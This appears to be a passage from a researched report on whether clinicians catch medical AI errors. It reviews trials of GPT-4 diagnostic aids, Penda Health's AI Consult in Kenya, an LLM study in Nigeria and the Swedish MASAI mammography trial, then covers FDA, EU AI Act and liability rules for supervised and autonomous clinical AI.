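The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Work by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against deskilling, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". The question is still open, and a three-month comparison couldn't settle it.

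If a reviewer's ability to catch errors fell by the same proportion as adenoma detection did in Poland, *d* in the first example would drop from 50% to about 40%, and the AI error rate at which review breaks even would rise from 5.7% to 7.0%. Deskilling could do more damage to a system that defers, because clinicians would get worse at the cases the software can't handle.

### What helps

Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians. Besides the failed heatmaps, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but tested only correct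 advice. An explanation that made people more likely to accept any advice would look helpful in such a test, but could do harm when the advice is wrong.

There is less evidence on training. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Lectures may work better when combined with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

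Having the clinician decide first looks more promising. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. But deciding first means the doctor has to do all the work before she gets any help. That may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but it would defeat the purpose of software that drafts notes and orders.

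A hospital could save some time by having the doctor decide first and alerting her only when the software disagrees. Suppose each is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 180. If the doctor reconsiders those and gets 70% right, 936 of the 1,000 final answers are correct, compared with 900 for either alone. She gets no alert for the 10 questions that both get wrong. If their mistakes overlap more, there are more such questions and fewer useful alerts. Every participant became more accurate in the pilot study of guided deferral, which used a similar arrangement.

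The best direct test of a remedy with a fairly recent model evaluated warnings about unreliable AI advice. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw the advice alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

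The result is encouraging, but the traffic light may work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, and other LLMs may find those easy to recognise. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make it too, especially if they learned from similar text. The light would then be green, and a doctor who trusted it could be less likely to catch the mistake than if she had seen no light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

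Hospitals could also plant test errors in routine work, as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert. If a doctor signs 60 drafted orders a day and the software alters one in 200, she would see about six planted errors in 20 working days. A clinic with 20 such doctors would collect 120 results in that time. If the doctors caught 48, the clinic would know that they catch roughly 40% of errors of that kind. If a doctor missed a planted error, the software would have to cancel it before it reached a patient.

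None of these experiments tested whether planting errors makes doctors more careful. The clearer benefit of planting errors is that a hospital could estimate *d* for its own doctors, under real time pressure and with errors as rare as it chose to make them. To estimate *o*, the hospital would also have to follow up the cases in which doctors overrode the software and find out whether the doctors were right.

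## Whether clinicians with AI do better, and whether patients benefit

Clinicians who miss some of an AI's errors can still do better with the AI than without it. Researchers test this by comparing clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who don't. The results can help a doctor decide whether a tool is worth using, but a hospital deciding whether the tool needs a doctor has to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone. To learn whether patients get better, researchers need a trial that follows them after the visit, since neither comparison shows this.

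### What the pooled studies find

In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Overall, the pairs did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics.

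These results are consistent with each other. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of the time, an AI about 80%, and the doctor with the AI about 77%. The AI has improved the doctor's accuracy by about seven percentage points, but it would be right more often on its own. People could cite such a study to argue either that AI should assist doctors or that it should replace them.

Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. In cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies in which sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% with AI and specificity from 82% to 87%, though the overall gain was not statistically significant. The evidence on LLMs is more limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that documentation improved but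 factual error rates stayed high, at roughly 26–36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always help.

Some researchers think such results are too pessimistic. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies behind the 106-experiment analysis that Emanuel and colleagues cite, and attributes their results to designs that paid too little attention to human learning. A doctor who reads six cases and is never told which answers were right can't learn when to trust the AI. In a hospital she would have months to learn, but would often still get no feedback.

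UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and an LLM were more accurate than those of either alone.

### The GPT-4 trial of 2024

The best-known disappointing result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them using only their usual reference sources and half also using GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

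The doctors had access to an AI that scored far better than they did, but it barely helped them. Perhaps they asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions they disagreed with. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

In a sister trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. GPT-4 may help more with managing patients than with diagnosing them, but the two trials also used different cases and scoring rules, which could explain the different results.

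### Who should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors used this customised GPT-4 on the same cases as in Goh's trial. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors either to see the AI's analysis first or to write their own answers first and then paste them into the AI with the case.

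| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median. The AI's lead over the pairs was not statistically significant and was based on only 30 AI answers.

The doctors in the doctor-first group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. Their 7-point gain after seeing it therefore includes any gain from just looking at the case again. The trial had no group that took a second look without AI.

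The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. That seems to conflict with the advice to have clinicians decide before seeing any AI output. The likely reason is that the AI was usually better than the doctors on these cases, so being swayed by it usually helped. If the AI's output contained planted errors, as in the Pakistani trials, showing it first could do harm.

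In the doctor-first group, the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A hospital would want to know how serious those 12 declines were.

The AI was also influenced by the doctor's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's initial diagnoses and the AI's. When the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though they had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, so withholding those answers until the AI has finished is probably safer.

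Everett and colleagues credit the design of their custom GPT-4 for the improvement on Goh's trial, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, as did doctors alone. That is plausible, but the trials used different doctors, and only 8% of Everett's had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A fair test would randomly assign similar doctors to the custom version or to ordinary GPT-4.

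### An AI that checks the clinician

These doctors were all reading written cases, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed real patients. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites in his argument about process and outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool AI Consult and 51 to use the same record software without it.

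AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI check the clinician. It runs GPT-4o in the background, reads the officer's notes as the officer writes them, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red warns of something critical. In terms of the earlier review formula, the officer now makes the errors and the AI proposes the corrections, which take effect only if the officer accepts them.

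The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is also consistent with AI making no difference.

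### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

The group with more failures had the better result after adjustment. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 failed (3.0%) | 20 of 500 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 failed (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 of 2,000 failed (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 failed (1.8%) |

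Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients.

The Kenyan trial was open to this problem because it randomised 103 officers rather than thousands of patients, and patients at some clinics were split unevenly between officers with and without AI. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and for some officers having more failures than others.

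The adjusted figure is the better guide, because a patient's clinic can affect the risk of failure whether or not the officer has AI. It means about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

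### Better notes and neglected warnings

The panel's physicians also read 2,000 of the officers' notes. With AI, the odds that they rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. AI made no clear difference to the use of antibiotics for fever or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

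Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents, not including building and maintaining the system.

The panel then examined 1,000 cases with a red alert. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (92%), and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases (72%). At least 484 of those 716 were not outright refusals, so officers must often have followed some of the advice when the panel thought they should have followed more.

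If the panel was right, a better model would have helped only a little, because most of the advice was already sound and more of the potential benefit was lost when officers decided what to do with it. But the panel worked from written records, and an officer who skipped a recommended test may have known that the patient couldn't pay for it.

### The earlier Penda study

Penda had already tried AI Consult, also with GPT-4o, in a larger study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the study as quality improvement, and it was not a randomised trial. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study's figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared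 with about 35% without it.

Seven of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, which is another reason to have people check an AI's grading.

Despite their contrasting headlines, both studies found better notes and plans with AI, and neither found a significant benefit for patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians used AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

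The earlier study also suggests that clinicians can learn from an AI that checks their work. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging them to use it, whereas the trial added no incentives. Encouragement might therefore get officers to use some of the advice they neglected in the trial, as long as it didn't also lead them to accept the 4% that was unsafe.

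### Judges who had met the patient

In both Penda studies, physicians judged the quality of care from notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether such judgments are accurate. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025, community health workers interviewed 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. An LLM commented on the plan and the worker revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan. For 491 of the patients, physicians saw the two versions in random order, without labels showing which had used AI.

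The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the AI and said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered that by less than one percentage point. The rate of missing medicines fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while tests that the physicians thought useless rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

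Three academic physicians who hadn't met the patients reviewed 59 of the cases from the notes. In their view, the AI cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians at the clinic, judging the same cases, found a fall of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the AI often prompted workers to treat. The academics may have understood the long-term danger better, or the clinic physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else was unlikely to take the tablets.

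The researchers also had laboratory tests as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The AI led workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia, and only one was positive (3.7%). Among all the patients screened, 11% had anaemia, so the AI seems to have been no good at choosing whom to test, though 27 tests are too few to be sure. It also led workers to cancel 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. In the one case that would have been positive, the AI's advice was to make sure the test was positive before giving treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

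Health workers were poor at separating good advice from bad. The LLM recommended almost four changes per patient. By GPT-5's classification, workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. Incomplete notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physicians' fuller description of each patient, its advice on tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

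Agreement with a physician is an imperfect standard, because the physicians themselves ordered no test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The study also can't show what would have happened to patients under the workers' plans, because the physicians treated everyone. Its main lesson is that the same revised plans looked much better on paper than they did to someone who had met the patient, which is a reason to trust the Kenyan notes less than the Kenyan telephone calls.

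### Dividing mammograms by risk

The strongest evidence that AI can help without harming patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

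The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas. An early analysis found that using the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% (Kohli, 2026, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*).

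The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Some are cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

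AusDoc's headline goes further than that. The rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. A rough calculation from those counts gives a plausible range of 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. The trial does establish that radiologists could do much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

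In an early analysis, screening with AI support also found 29% more cancers. Epocrates reports that double reading found 73.8% of cancers, which works out at about 5.0 per 1,000 women. A 29% increase would bring that to 6.4, or roughly 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, while other women may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Finding out which is more common would require following the women for much longer and counting deaths.

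MASAI supports a cautious way of dividing work by risk. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. CoDoC would have gone further by accepting the model's answer for many women without a radiologist reading their mammograms, and MASAI can't show that this would be safe.

### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

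*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The Kenyan trial shows why those outcomes are hard to measure.

Bad outcomes are rare in primary care, so trials need many patients to detect an improvement. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few changes to care halve the failure rate. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. They estimate that detecting a difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put that number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

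One reason they are rare is that most patients have mild illnesses. A child with a cold who gets a needless antibiotic has had worse care than one who doesn't, but both will usually be well within two weeks.

Fourteen days is also too short to measure some of the largest benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert she would have sent him home, and if his cold had then cleared up, a trial like the Kenyan one would have counted his visit as a success.

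Good advice sometimes has no effect because nobody acts on it. Officers neglected many of the red alerts. Even after a correct new diagnosis of high blood pressure, fewer than a quarter of patients started treatment, with or without AI.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, as the earlier Penda study suggests, and one in 20 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure within 14 days. AI would then prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 visits, lowering the rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. A trial would need roughly 95,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The Kenyan result is therefore compatible both with the tool preventing thousands of errors a year and with it only improving the notes.

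MASAI avoided most of these difficulties. It had about 106,000 participants, followed them for up to two years, and measured an outcome closely linked to the task, since a missed cancer tends to show up later. General tools like AI Consult have no single outcome of this kind, but researchers could study one condition with a common, easily measured outcome. If they enrolled only patients with high blood pressure and measured their blood pressure again after six months, every patient would contribute a result, and a few thousand patients might be enough to detect an effect.

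## Who answers for harm from supervised AI

In the United States, a clinician's supervision of medical software can determine whether regulators examine the software before its release. It also affects whom a patient can sue if harmed. Neither regulatory law nor liability law requires anyone to measure how many of the software's errors the clinician catches.

### Software that escapes device review

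Since December 2016, federal law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information
- it supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment
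- it enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on them.

The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is a medical device no matter how closely a radiologist checks its results. The exemption matters most for software that works from text, including many LLM tools.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and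 past antibiotics. Such a program may still legally be a device, so the agency could reverse this policy without a new law.

A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside the FDA's medical device rules, but one that predicts trouble within 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

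### The reward for adding a clinician

Suppose a company has an LLM that turns a list of symptoms into likely diagnoses. The company may avoid FDA review if it sells the program to doctors and shows the evidence behind each suggestion, but the same program counts as a medical device if the company offers it to patients. Although the model would make the same mistakes in both versions, adding a doctor could save the company the cost and delay of a review.

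The exemption makes sense if doctors catch the software's mistakes. But it depends on what the software enables a doctor to do, and the company doesn't have to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. Seeing the basis for a prediction may not be enough, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the deliberately biased models in the 2023 experiment.

The FDA can end a software product's exemption from its rules if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments. But makers of exempt software, unlike device makers, don't have to report injuries to the agency, so it may be slow to learn of a problem.

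### State rules on prescriptions and insurance

Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, 2025).

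Penn LDI cites California's ban on using AI to deny insurance coverage. The law, SB 1120, requires a licensed professional to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary, but insurers can still automate approvals.

### What Utah's agreements say about responsibility

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its renewal service. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have against the company. Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies that signed the agreement from claims arising from its work.

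Utah's main concession is that it will not take licensing action against a clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as that is her only role and she has no direct contact with the patient. This protection may not cover a physician's review of a renewal, because reviewing goes beyond being the named prescriber. It also does not stop a patient from suing the named prescriber, though a court would have to decide what duty she owed to someone whose case she never saw.

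The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability. Doctronic's agreement doesn't fit that description neatly, because it shields the named prescriber from discipline and leaves the company open to lawsuits. The software has no medical licence for the state to revoke, but the state can end the agreement and a patient can seek compensation.

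Whether a harmed patient would get compensation depends partly on the AI company's insurance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

The newer pilots raise the same problem. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's acne prescriptions carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them. However, a physician chosen by the state licensing board will oversee the reviews. Utah has agreed not to enforce parts of its medical practice and telehealth laws against August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor therapy, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

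### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
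- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The maker of a mammography program might have to tell radiologists which tumours the program tends to miss and make its flags easy to reject. The hospital has a separate duty to assign competent people to supervise it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinician to approve each case. The amount of oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a retinal test that runs on its own could comply if someone monitors it and can switch it off. The article also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The Pakistani trial of doctors trained to use AI suggested that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

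The EU AI Act works alongside EU medical device law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. AI that needs this check as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body can assess it against both sets of requirements together.

The postponed rules apply to these devices from 2 August 2028. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as pricing health insurance. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, would not apply to them directly.

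### One missed cancer, three ways

Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small tumour but nobody acts on it. Eighteen months later, a doctor finds advanced cancer. To win a negligence claim in the United States, she must show that someone owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused her harm.

A patient can fail to prove that a mistake caused her harm even when the mistake is obvious. If prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 20%, she can't show that she would probably have survived even with prompt treatment. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance, and others don't.

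Suppose a radiologist agrees with AI software that has missed a tumour on a mammogram. A court would compare her with a reasonably careful radiologist reading the same image, so the AI's answer wouldn't excuse her if a careful colleague would have seen the tumour. Her employer would usually be liable for her negligence too. It might also be at fault, for example if it had bought the software without checking that it worked on local patients.

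The patient could sue the maker under product liability, which covers harm from defective products. The patient might argue that a safer design was feasible or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. But one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because every such program misses some. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The maker could also argue that it sold the program as an aid and that the radiologist was supposed to make her own judgement.

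Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. It generally allows claims over devices that the agency cleared as equivalent to earlier ones, which is how medical AI usually reaches the market.

**The AI correctly flags a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag.** The patient would have little reason to sue the maker unless, for example, the program displayed its warning badly. The case against the radiologist looks stronger because the record contains a correct warning. Yet dismissing it may have been reasonable if, as with the thyroid nodule, most of the flags she dismisses are false alarms. A jury would hear only about the missed cancer.

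If AI software clears a mammogram without a radiologist seeing it and the patient is harmed as a result, the patient would probably sue the software's maker and the clinic, and perhaps a doctor who had agreed to supervise the service.

It is unclear what standard the software would have to meet. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers and radiologists miss 15%, but this woman's tumour would have been obvious to almost any radiologist. The software might seem reasonably safe by the standard for a product, because it misses fewer cancers overall, but missing her tumour would have been careless by the standard for a radiologist.

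Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace it was unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does. Courts haven't settled such questions, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". A contract can settle part of the question, as with the retinal software whose maker accepts liability.

The EU has gone further in writing rules for makers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A patient must show a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the maker was negligent. A court can presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claims against doctors still depend on national law. In 2025, the Commission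 withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### What mock jurors decided

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a hypothetical case in which a radiologist had missed either a lung cancer or a brain bleed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Lung cancer | Brain bleed |
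|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 64% | 50% |
| AI found it | 79% | 73% |

Overriding the AI when it was right made the radiologist's position much worse, and following it when it was wrong gave her little or no protection. This supports the earlier argument that a doctor has a personal reason to accept a flag she thinks is wrong. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist, so a hospital may want to keep good records of its software's false alarms.

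In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor choosing a drug dose (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Accepting rather than rejecting AI advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability. But rejecting AI advice to give unusual care did not offer similar protection.

Participants in both experiments read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the scan and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which side jurors would sympathize with than of how often a doctor would lose.

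### Licensing the software

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which *JAMA* published online on 29 April 2026, Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter propose that AI that acts alone should have to earn a licence, somewhat as a doctor does. Emanuel also led the *JAMA* essay in favour of autonomous AI, and Wachter is the physician who calls care by AI alone "economy class".

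Bergman explained to Penn LDI how an AI would get a licence. It would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then have to work under supervision in a clinic, where human clinicians would review its cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. The licence would cover defined tasks in that setting and last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

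A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify medical AI systems, and its decisions would bind the states. Hospitals would have to test each system on their own patients, report harm, and arrange for the system to hand over difficult cases. States could still set rules on supervision and scope of practice.

The exam would exclude few leading models, since they already do very well on MedQA, which is based on the same exam. Most of the protection would have to come from the supervised period. As in Utah, that period might include too few patients to show that serious errors are rare, and it would depend on reviewers who may miss mistakes.

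A company can also replace its model several times before a one-year licence expires, so the new office would have to decide which updates require another supervised period. Requiring one for every update might make patients wait months for a correction, but a lax rule could let a company deploy an untested model under the previous model's licence.

The AMA rejects the idea that AI can hold a physician's licence. A licence would also be a weaker check on software than on a doctor, who can lose her livelihood. Revoking an AI's licence would punish the developer but wouldn't compensate an injured patient. Congress would still need to decide whether the developer, the hospital or both should pay, and whether the developer must carry insurance.

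Some groups want states to do the licensing. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider and have states pay for its services. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would bar regulations that protect the economic interests of human clinicians. Bergman, however, would discourage states from certifying competence themselves. If each state set its own standard, a company could start in the state with the easiest test.

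In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests evaluating generative AI devices partly as medicine evaluates clinicians, but without licensing them. It would start with tests of knowledge and safety, then look at evidence from real or realistic use. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper also treats a system as riskier the more it acts alone and the more harm a wrong output could do. The paper proposes no binding rules, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

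The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, says it has been reluctant to do this in practice, though earlier guidance allowed it.
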